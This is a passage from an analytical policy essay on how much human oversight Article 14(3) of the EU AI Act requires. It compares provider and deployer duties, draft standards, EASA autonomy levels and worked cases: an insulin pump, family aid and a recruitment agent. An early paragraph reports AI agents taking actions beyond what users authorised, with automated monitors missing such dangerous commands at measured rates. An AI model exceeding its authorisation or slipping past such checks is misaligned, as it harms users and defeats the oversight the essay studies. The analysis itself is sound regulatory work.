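The model of residual harm includes the detection rate, which Anthropic's experiment shows a company can measure for a particular task. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* proposes a similar test for Article 14. Overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. Researchers could also compare several designs for the same job. The paper contrasts this with a checklist, on which an auditor might tick a box for training or a stop button without learning whether anyone used either well.

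Such tests are expensive and require people with experience in psychology or the study of how people use computers. The results may not transfer from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, for example whether it should do so after each software update or change of staff.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a bank plants 100 errors and its officers catch 80, the true detection rate is plausibly between about 71% and 87%. If catching an error lets the officers avert all the harm from it, between 13% and 29% of the total harm remains, so the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. Planting more errors narrows the range but makes the test less realistic, because officers start to expect mistakes. Anthropic kept its dangerous commands rare by showing each tester only one, so it needed 1,053 testers to get 1,053 observations.

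The result also depends on which errors the testers choose. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After Anthropic strengthened it, the check missed 7% of the synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, reports that auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised in a separate test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich. The user's instructions in that test varied in how specific they were, and auto mode let some kinds of file changes through without a check. A provider could base its detection rate on any of these tests, and the result of the risk calculation would vary widely depending on which one it chose.

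Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is difficult to prove that automation bias has affected a decision, because for many decisions nobody can identify the correct, unbiased outcome. Planting errors to test human reviewers avoids this difficulty only when the tester knows the right answer. For example, a bank can insert an application in which the software has misread the applicant's income and count how many officers notice, but it cannot plant a kind of unfairness that nobody at the bank has recognised yet.

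## Who decides how much oversight is enough

Even when a bank knows how many errors its officers catch, someone has to decide whether they catch enough. Under Article 14(3), the provider decides first because it must identify every oversight measure before sale, including those it leaves to the deployer to implement.

### One instruction for every bank

The provider must fit oversight measures to the context of use, which each deployer knows much better than the provider does. Lawmakers acknowledged this problem in Article 9(5), which requires providers to consider the "presumable context" in which their customers will use the system.

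Suppose a provider sells its automatic credit software to a large bank that handles 10,000 applications a day and a small one that handles 100. The provider tells both banks to reread a random 5% of refusals. A fault then causes the software to wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, and officers notice 80% of the errors in the files they read. The large bank will almost certainly find the fault on the first day. The small bank has one wrong refusal a day and a 4% chance of catching it, so it will take 25 working days on average to find the fault.

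The provider's instruction should have specified a number of files to reread, not a percentage. If each bank refuses a fifth of its applicants, the large bank must reread about 0.6% of its refusals, and the small one about 46%, to have a 90% chance of finding the fault within five working days. Both come to roughly ten files a day. But the provider still can't know from its instruction which bank will give its officers enough time to read them.

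The deployer has limited power to correct the provider's choice. VDE, a German technology association, lists the deployer's tasks as following the instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, checking that input data suits the purpose, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources for this. A bank can therefore choose who rereads the files and add its own checks, but it can't drop a measure it finds too burdensome. If the measures are too light, the Act does not clearly require the bank to add more until it has reason to think using the system presents a risk.

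Providers also have commercial reasons to require too little oversight or too much. Light measures make the software cheaper to run and easier to sell, while an instruction to study every file lets the provider blame the bank when something goes wrong. Article 14(3)(b) gives some protection against such instructions because measures left to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which hardly describes a measure that no customer could staff.

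### AESIA's different division of labour

Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, leaves the deployer to choose a system's level of autonomy based on the use case and to document the choice. The provider must build the mechanisms each level needs. This departs from Article 14(3), which makes the level of autonomy one of the facts the provider must take into account before sale. AESIA doesn't explain the departure in its comments on that paragraph, nor does it interpret "commensurate" there.

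The kind of software AESIA had in mind may explain it. AESIA wrote the guide for providers who design a system "according to the requirements of the deployer", and it expects the deployer to run acceptance tests. That suits a ministry that commissions its own software for awarding social aid, but a bank that buys the same product as 200 other banks has no such influence over the design.

The two approaches are compatible if the provider offers several settings, identifies suitable oversight measures for each before sale, and lets the bank choose a setting based on its knowledge of its own staff and customers. A bank that altered the software to act more independently than any of these settings allow would be outside the provider's instructions. If the change was substantial, Article 25 would make the bank the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

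### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could narrow the provider's discretion. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it requests such standards from recognised standards bodies, reviews the results and cites the satisfactory ones in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply. Other providers may comply by different means, but they have to show that they do.

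CEN and CENELEC, the bodies drafting these standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025, they agreed to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, and AESIA's guide still refers to that version. The drafters have since split it, and Part 1 now covers only logging, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight from March 2026, and by August Part 3 covered only human oversight. Germany's standards institute published that draft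 on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The drafters still have to address the comments, and the Commission has to assess the final text, so a citation in the Official Journal by the end of 2026 looks very unlikely.

The table of contents, which DIN publishes for free, gives some idea of how the drafters want to scale oversight. It starts with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", then moves to the selection of measures, which are grouped into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover overload, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the measures. The level of autonomy does not appear in any heading.

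A reaction timeframe could determine how often people have to check. Suppose a refused applicant has ten days before the seller offers the house to someone else, and the bank needs five days to investigate a fault and reopen the affected applications. The bank then has five days to discover the fault. A weekly review is too slow, but a review twice a week could be enough if it reliably finds such faults. This calculation leaves out autonomy, although in the advisory version an officer could also have stopped the letter before the ten days began.

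If the clauses match their headings, the draft is closest to the reading based on residual risk. Approval of every output is not among the three categories and seems to appear only in the part on remote biometric identification, under a heading about preventing unreviewed identifications. The draft would therefore not match AESIA's preference for approving each action. But the headings leave important points open, such as whether the clause on infeasible intervention would let a very fast system run with other safeguards or require the provider to slow it down.

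The standard probably won't set an amount of oversight for any particular use. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the draft, the standard applies across sectors and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Because the same text has to work for credit software and for a valve in a gas network, its drafters can prescribe a method for deciding how often to check, but can hardly prescribe the frequency.

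### Guidance from ISO and the Commission

An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, will have less legal effect, because following its guidance would not in itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act. It had reached the draft stage by late 2025, with comments open in Germany until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). A provider might still cite it as evidence of the state of the art, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account.

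The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements are the most natural place to explain what "commensurate" means. Article 96 requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, so they should cover both the oversight requirement and how responsibility is divided between companies. The Commission had still not issued them in autumn 2026. They will be free to read and can include worked examples, but they will not bind the Court of Justice.

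The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" under Article 41 if the standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers would then have to follow the specifications or justify a solution that is at least equivalent.

### What deployers will have to report

Some deployers must describe their own circumstances in a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank therefore needs one before it starts using its credit software. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Once the template is final, these deployers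 will have to use it.

The template follows the list in Article 27(1), which includes a description of how the deployer implements human oversight "according to the instructions for use". That description covers whether the bank carries out the provider's measures, but not whether those measures are enough. For example, a bank could truthfully report that ten reviewers have 25 seconds for each file without assessing whether that is enough time.

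The assessment could still reduce the gap between what the provider knows and what the bank knows. The bank has to describe its processes, the people affected and the specific risks to them, and update the information when it changes. It also has to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If 40 banks use the same software, the authority could see that for a similar number of applications some assign two reviewers and others assign 30, and ask them to explain the difference. A draft notice published with the template covers how the assessment relates to the provider's obligations.

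*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate Commission document, a research ethics note that rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. Autonomy is not one of the factors. Researchers do not average the ratings, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a very high risk of discrimination. The note is meant for applicants for EU research funding and "does not constitute official EU guidance", but a bank could use the same scale to decide where its reviewers should spend their time.

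### How the aviation regulator grades AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already links its expectations to graded levels of AI authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without someone else's approval. It set out the levels in a March 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance to companies seeking approval for systems based on machine learning.

| Level | What the system does | Authority the person keeps |
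|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, but the person can take over after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A company first works out which tasks its system takes over and what authority the pilot or air traffic controller keeps. The system's resulting level, together with how serious a failure would be, determines which of EASA's objectives the company has to meet. A system that advises a pilot should explain its advice in a form the pilot can use at that moment. At level 2, EASA adds objectives on how the person and the system share tasks and communicate. At level 2B, these include a shared awareness of the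 situation, because either may have to adjust to what the other is doing.

By analogy, the bank's advisory software would be at level 1B. The automatic version would be at level 2B if an employee supervised its decisions as it made them, and at level 3A if someone stepped in only after an alert. If nobody could step in, it would be at level 3B, an arrangement that Article 14 would rule out.

At higher EASA levels, where systems are more autonomous, the person has less authority, and the additional objectives mostly apply to the design of the system and its interface. EASA does not ask people to approve more decisions. This supports the view that autonomy calls for a different kind of oversight. This approach also avoids much of the circularity in the commensurate clause. An EASA level partly describes the oversight a company has planned, but the company must then show that a person could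 perform the planned role.

The 2024 paper covers only levels 1 and 2, so the scheme is least developed for the most autonomous systems. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach into detailed specifications. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft systems because aviation law is in Section B of Annex I, so EASA's levels are a model for applying the clause rather than an interpretation of it.

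### Fixed tiers or case-by-case judgement

The main advantage of fixed tiers is predictability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. Uncertainty is especially hard on small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department. With tiers, a small lender could look up its obligations, and an authority could quickly check whether the lender had met them.

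But tiers fit individual cases badly. A tier that required banks to reread 5% of the refusals from every automatic credit system would repeat the mistake in the provider's instruction, under which one bank found a fault in a day and the other took a month to find the same one. Tiers also encourage companies to design their systems to stay just below a threshold. If the advisory tier were cheaper, a bank could stay in it by having an officer click "approve" on every refusal.

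Aviation has advantages that most high-risk uses lack. A regulator examines the product before anyone flies with it, and pilots have licences and standard training. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance, and the overseers may be teachers, recruiters or loan officers with no common qualification. The same tier could therefore mean very different things in practice.

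A better compromise would be for the law to set the required result and let providers choose the method. For each type of harm, a rule could set the longest time that a recurring fault may go unnoticed, and the provider could choose between sampling, alerts and approval. Companies would have a definite target, and a bank could not comply by adding an approval click that catches no faults. Fixed procedures, such as the two-person check on biometric matches, still make sense for narrow uses that lawmakers understand well.

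### Value questions in private committees

Someone would have to choose that longest time, and engineering alone cannot determine how long an applicant should have to live with a wrongful refusal. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the EU makes such choices. It argued that a few large companies dominate the AI standards committee, and that the public should be able to see the minutes and the experts' affiliations. The following month, the Commission told the group that it had no documents showing those affiliations.

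Outsiders find it hard to follow the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. In Germany, the draft on human oversight costs at least €105.20. Britain's BSI, however, invites people to read and comment on the draft on its website, where the draft's page shows four comments.

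In its reply, the European Commission defended its supervision of the process. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not take part in the drafting, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. Parliament or a member state can still object after the Commission cites a standard. However, the Commission wrote that it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the legal requirements.

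That limit matters more for the commensurate clause in Article 14(3) than for most of the Act. If a standard described a stop function that left a machine in a dangerous state, the Commission could reject the standard as contrary to Article 14(4). But Article 14(3) has no scale for the amount of oversight, so very different scales would fit its wording, and the Commission would have little legal basis for preferring one to another.

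The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of non-binding suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The rules on standard-setting may change anyway, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the current one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

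The critics are right about transparency but only partly right that private bodies make law. Providers do not have to follow a standard, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and the Court of Justice can interpret Article 14 itself. The drafters may also avoid the value question by prescribing only a procedure, as the draft's headings suggest. Each provider would then choose its own acceptable delay and record the reasons in technical documentation. Authorities can demand that documentation, but a refused applicant will probably never see it.

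## Three systems judged under each reading

An insulin pump, a system that awards public aid and an AI agent that recruits staff differ in how fast they act and how easily people can undo their mistakes. The three readings of the commensurate clause often require different oversight for the same system, but some of these differences come from disputed facts. A difference comes from the readings themselves if their supporters would still require different oversight after agreeing on how often the system errs and how many of its errors people catch.

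### An insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they need to receive it throughout the day. Too much can cause unconsciousness and death within hours, while too little usually does harm more slowly. In AESIA's guide to oversight, the insulin pump proposes a dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient fills the pump with that amount and takes it. A companion guide of the same date, AESIA (2025), describes a pump that delivers insulin automatically after predicting a trend from blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen.

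The companion guide is closer to the automated pumps that people wear. A sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm raises, lowers or suspends the flow of insulin. Most of these pumps are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still announces meals and confirms the insulin for them. One of them, Control-IQ, forecasts glucose half an hour ahead, suspends background insulin if the forecast is dangerously low, and delivers at most one automatic correction dose an hour. Pumps also have maximum doses, and alarms for low glucose, a blocked tube or a lost sensor signal. The wearer of a hybrid pump is in the loop for meals and on the loop the rest of the time.

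Some of these pumps may not be AI systems under the Act, because the Commission's guidelines exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The trade magazine Medical Device Developments, however, suggests that the definition could cover fairly simple automation, and discusses an infusion pump that changes the dose within preset boundaries. If the dosing software is AI, it is very likely high-risk. The lawyer Nils Lölfing gives AI that regulates dosing in an infusion pump as an example, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Lölfing advises companies to document human oversight in their medical device paperwork instead of preparing a separate AI Act file.

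Automated insulin pumps have done well in trials. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, includes a trial of Control-IQ by Wadwa and colleagues in 102 children aged two to five. For 13 weeks, 68 children used the automated system and 34 had standard care (a pump or injections, plus a glucose sensor). Time in the target glucose range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% of the day in the automated group and from 54.9% to 55.9% in the standard-care group. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day.

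*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, another 2026 review, describes a trial of fully automated dosing, in which users do not have to announce meals. Twenty-six adults on dialysis used the automated system and conventional treatment for 20 days each. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with automation and 37.7% without it, and they spent slightly less time with low glucose when using the automated system. One person had a severe low during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time. A single episode is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why a pump has to stop in a safe state. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, describe the studies in type 2 diabetes as few and often small.

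Having a doctor approve each dose is very unlikely to be safer for a pump that adjusts every five minutes, though neither trial tested this. If a doctor needs 30 seconds for each of the 288 adjustments the pump can make in a day, one patient takes up 2.4 hours of the doctor's time daily. A hospital with 200 such patients needs 480 hours a day, much of it at night. Delay is also dangerous. If the pump forecasts low blood sugar 30 minutes ahead and the doctor takes 20 minutes to approve suspending the insulin, only 10 minutes of warning remain.

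Approval makes more sense for unusually large doses, where a short wait does less harm than a serious mistake. A pump could be allowed to reduce insulin by itself but need the wearer's confirmation for any dose above a set size. AESIA's arrangement could also work for a product that proposes a new treatment plan once a week.

On the view that more autonomy calls for more oversight, an automatic pump needs more oversight than an advisory one. Requiring approval for each adjustment would probably make the pump more dangerous. Supporters of this view would do better to ask for stronger powers and better training, such as letting the clinic change the pump's limits remotely and teaching the wearer to recognise a faulty sensor.

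On the view that autonomy permits lighter oversight, the wearer responds to alarms and the clinic reviews the data at ordinary appointments. Most participants in the dialysis trial said they spent less time managing their diabetes with the automated system, and on this view the law should not take that benefit away.

The view based on residual risk starts with the faults that the limits and alarms miss. For example, if a sensor reads too high, the pump delivers insulin the wearer does not need. A doctor who approves doses remotely sees the same wrong number and may well approve them. The wearer can discover the fault with a finger-prick test, so under this view the wearer should do the check. The view also requires more oversight for a two-year-old than for an adult with the same pump, because a parent has to receive the alarms and act on them.

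The wearer would do much of the overseeing in all three arrangements, but a private patient is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, hospitals are expected to be mainly deployers, with a duty to inform their staff about human oversight. But hospital staff are not with the wearer when an alarm sounds at night, so the provider has to design alarms and instructions for patients and parents as well as clinicians.

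Most of the disagreement about approving doses is factual, because few people would insist on approval if they agreed that it harmed patients. The readings still differ when a provider removes the meal confirmation from a hybrid pump. This makes the pump more autonomous, which is a reason for more oversight under one reading and for lighter oversight under another. Under the reading based on residual risk, the amount of oversight needed depends on whether confirmation prevented more mistakes than it caused, since people forget to confirm meals and misjudge how much they have eaten.

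### Public aid for families

AESIA's second example is a system that public authorities use to award aid to families. It collects data on the household, predicts the short-term risk of social exclusion, and works out whether the family qualifies and the range in which the amount should fall. Wrongly refusing aid can leave a family without money for rent or food, while wrongly granting it costs the public money and can also hurt the family if the authority later demands repayment.

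AESIA's two guides also describe this system's autonomy differently. In the AESIA guide to the examples, the system directly determines both access and amount. In the AESIA guide to oversight, it only makes proposals, and an official must validate each one using the family's economic and social information. The guide to oversight justifies this validation mainly by the impact on the family, but also by the fact that a system of this kind can wait. For the pump, AESIA supports validation because a dose takes effect immediately. Since AESIA recommends the same check whether or not a decision can wait, speed is a poor explanation of its advice.

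The following figures are invented to compare AESIA's arrangement with two more automatic ones. Suppose 1,000 families apply for aid and 600 are entitled to it. The software wrongly refuses 30 of these 600 and wrongly grants aid to 20 of the other 400, so it proposes 410 refusals and 590 grants. Officials notice 80% of the errors in the files they read. If refusals are fully automatic, a third of the wrongly refused families appeal, and all who appeal win.

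| Arrangement | Files officials read | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful grants left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official validates every case | 1,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Grants are automatic; an official reviews every refusal | 410 | 6 | 20 |
| All decisions are automatic, with a right of appeal | Appeals only | 20 | 20 |

Reviewing only refusals protects families from wrongful refusal just as well as validating everything, with less than half the reading. It may protect them better if time is short. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the 410 refusals takes about 137 hours. Officials who had to validate all 1,000 cases in the same time would have about eight minutes for each and might notice fewer errors.

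But the system also sets the amount. If a family entitled to €600 a month gets €200, the software counts this as a grant, and nobody reviews it. An authority that automates grants should also check unusually low awards, or let families ask for a review without a formal appeal.

On the view that more autonomy calls for more oversight, the automatic grants need extra attention because no official sees them before they take effect. An official might review a sample every week. Yet these decisions harm families least often, so the severity of harm would be a reason to focus on refusals instead. Supporters of this view can reply that the clause also mentions risk, which may outweigh autonomy here. On the view that autonomy permits lighter oversight, the authority could track the grants through overall figures and keep its officials for refusals. The view based on residual risk leads to much the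 same arrangement, but with more checks on low awards.

The views differ more about fully automatic decisions. This arrangement would match the other two on wrongful refusals only if 24 of the 30 wrongly refused families appealed and won, rather than ten. Even then, those families would have to wait for the money. People who think autonomy calls for more oversight would either reject this arrangement or require officials to look for wrongful refusals without waiting for an appeal. People who favour lighter oversight could accept it if a trained team monitored refusal rates and could reopen cases. People who judge by residual risk would first require the authority to find out how many families appeal.

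That number depends partly on the system's design. AESIA wants the system to explain to a family, in plain language, why it refused them and what would have to change for them to qualify. A parent who is told only that she was refused may give up without learning that the software counted a job she has lost, which would be a good reason to appeal.

An appeal alone is not enough on any of the readings. Article 14 requires that people assigned to oversight be able to monitor the system, whereas a family sees only its own case. Somebody at the authority has to look at the wider pattern. AESIA would have the interface show officials how consistently the system treats families with similar characteristics, which could reveal, for example, that it refuses single parents more often than couples with the same income. (Data protection law sets further conditions for fully automatic refusals.)

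Even if both sides agreed on how many families appeal and how many errors officials catch, they could still disagree about the automatic grants because they read the Act's oversight requirement differently. Whether fully automatic refusals leave too many families without help depends mostly on the facts, though someone still has to decide how many is too many.

### A recruitment agent with three levels of autonomy

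Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to screen 300 job applications a year. The agent can work in one of three ways:

- **Ranking.** The agent ranks the applications. A recruiter decides whom to interview and writes to everyone.
- **Contact.** The agent also sends applicants questions and books interviews, but a recruiter approves every rejection.
- **Rejection.** The agent sends rejections by itself, and a recruiter monitors the results.

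The use and the classification are the same throughout. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover recruiting or selecting people under point 4(a), separately from managing existing staff. Selling the three functions as separate agents would not change the classification, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system. The main risks are that qualified people lose the chance of a job and that the agent discriminates against a group.

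If more autonomy calls for more oversight, the recruiter's work increases with each setting. When the system ranks candidates, she needs to understand the scores and be free to ignore them. When it contacts candidates, she also has to read some of the conversations. When it rejects candidates, someone must check the rejections before they go out, or at least be able to find and reverse them while the job is still open. Those who favour lighter oversight would let her monitor rejection rates and complaints instead of approving rejections.

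The view based on residual risk requires much the same safeguard in the ranking and rejection settings, such as having the recruiter read a random 30 of the low-ranked applications. If the recruiter reads only the 60 highest-ranked applications, the other 240 people have lost their chance, although the agent has rejected nobody. Moving to the rejection setting may change only who sends the 240 rejection letters. If the agent misreads foreign diplomas, it harms the same applicants in both settings.

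This difference does come from the readings, at least if "level of autonomy" means what the system is designed to do alone. Both sides can agree that nobody reads 240 of the applications and still disagree about whether a ranking tool needs less oversight than one that sends rejections. If autonomy instead depends on how much people actually do, the ranking tool is already highly autonomous for those 240 applicants, and most of the difference disappears.

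Letting the agent contact applicants introduces a new kind of mistake. Suppose an applicant asks to move her interview because of a hospital appointment, and the agent records that she has withdrawn. The recruiter approves every rejection but never sees this case, because the agent did not label it as a rejection. The provider could prevent this by stopping the agent from removing anyone from the list and by sending the recruiter any message that might end an application. Supporters of all three views could accept this, since it is cheap and leaves the agent free to book interviews.

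### The same agent at a small employer and on a large platform

Suppose the agent always works in the rejection setting and rejects 80% of applicants. A small employer uses it for 300 applications a year, while a recruitment platform uses it for 3 million on behalf of thousands of employers. If the agent wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, it harms three people a year at the small employer and 30,000 on the platform.

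Spending three minutes reading each rejection would take the small employer 12 hours a year and the platform 120,000 hours, or the working time of about 80 people. The small employer can hardly claim that this check is impractical. The platform has a better argument for sampling and monitoring, though a platform that handles 3 million applications might well be able to pay 80 reviewers.

Monitoring works much better on the platform than at the small employer. Suppose a tenth of applicants are over 50, and a fault raises their rejection rate from 80% to 85%. The small employer has 30 such applicants a year, so the fault adds one or two rejections a year, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The platform has about 820 a day, so the fault adds about 41 rejections a day. Chance alone would rarely move the daily figure by more than about 23, so an analyst who tracked this group could notice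 the problem within a day or two.

A wrongful rejection can also be more serious on the platform. If a candidate applies to 20 employers that each screen in their own way, she loses only one chance when one of them makes a mistake. If all 20 use the same agent and it misreads her diploma, she may lose all 20. Comparing error rates per application would not show this difference.

The agent's autonomy is the same in both places, so the view that more autonomy calls for more oversight gives no reason of its own to treat them differently. Its supporters have to rely on the other two factors in the clause, risk and context of use. If they insist on approval of every rejection, the result is sensible for the small employer but very expensive for the platform. Under the view that autonomy permits lighter oversight, replacing approval with monitoring is defensible on the platform but almost useless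 at the small employer, which has too few applicants for patterns to show. The view based on residual risk separates the two most easily. Under that view, the owner or a recruiter at the small employer reads every rejection, while the platform employs analysts, reviewers for unusual cases and someone who can suspend the agent.

The small employer still needs help with faults that can't be detected in only 300 applications. The provider is better placed to find them because it can combine results from many customers. AESIA's companion guide describes a suitable duty, post-market monitoring, under which providers collect users' experience with their systems so that they can correct errors. But this duty is separate from Article 14, and the small employer would still have to oversee its own use of the agent.

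The table shows the oversight each reading would most plausibly require, taking "more oversight" to include more frequent checks wherever people can do them, and "lighter oversight" to mean monitoring instead of approval.

| System | More autonomy calls for more oversight | More autonomy permits lighter oversight | Residual risk decides | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic insulin pump | Trained wearer; clinic can change limits remotely; approval of large doses | Wearer responds to alarms; clinic reviews data at appointments | Wearer checks for sensor faults; a parent does so for a young child | Facts: whether approval prevents more harm than it causes |
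| Aid: an official validates every case | Official studies each proposal | Same, because the system only advises | Official studies each proposal, with most time for likely refusals and low awards | Little difference |
| Aid: automatic grants, reviewed refusals | Official reviews refusals and rereads a sample of grants | Official reviews refusals; staff monitor totals for grants | Official reviews refusals and unusually low awards | Reading: whether autonomy alone justifies checking grants |
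| Aid: fully automatic, with appeal | Officials search for wrongful refusals, or the authority does not use this arrangement | Team monitors refusal rates and can reopen cases | Depends on how many wrongly refused families appeal and win | Mostly facts: appeal rates and the harm from waiting |
| Agent ranks applicants | Recruiter understands the scores and can ignore them | Recruiter decides, because the agent only advises | Recruiter also reads a sample of low-ranked applications | Reading, and the meaning of "autonomy" |
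| Agent contacts applicants | Recruiter approves rejections and reads some conversations | Recruiter approves rejections; built-in limits cover the rest | Recruiter sees any message that could end an application | Facts: how often the agent misunderstands replies |
| Agent rejects, small employer | Recruiter reads every rejection | Recruiter watches rejection rates and complaints | Recruiter reads every rejection; provider looks for wider faults | Reading at first, but monitoring so few cases is hardly effective |
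| Agent rejects, large platform | Reviewers check rejections before they go out | Analysts monitor groups and can suspend the agent | Analysts monitor groups; reviewers read samples and unusual cases | Both: the value of approval, and whether autonomy requires it |
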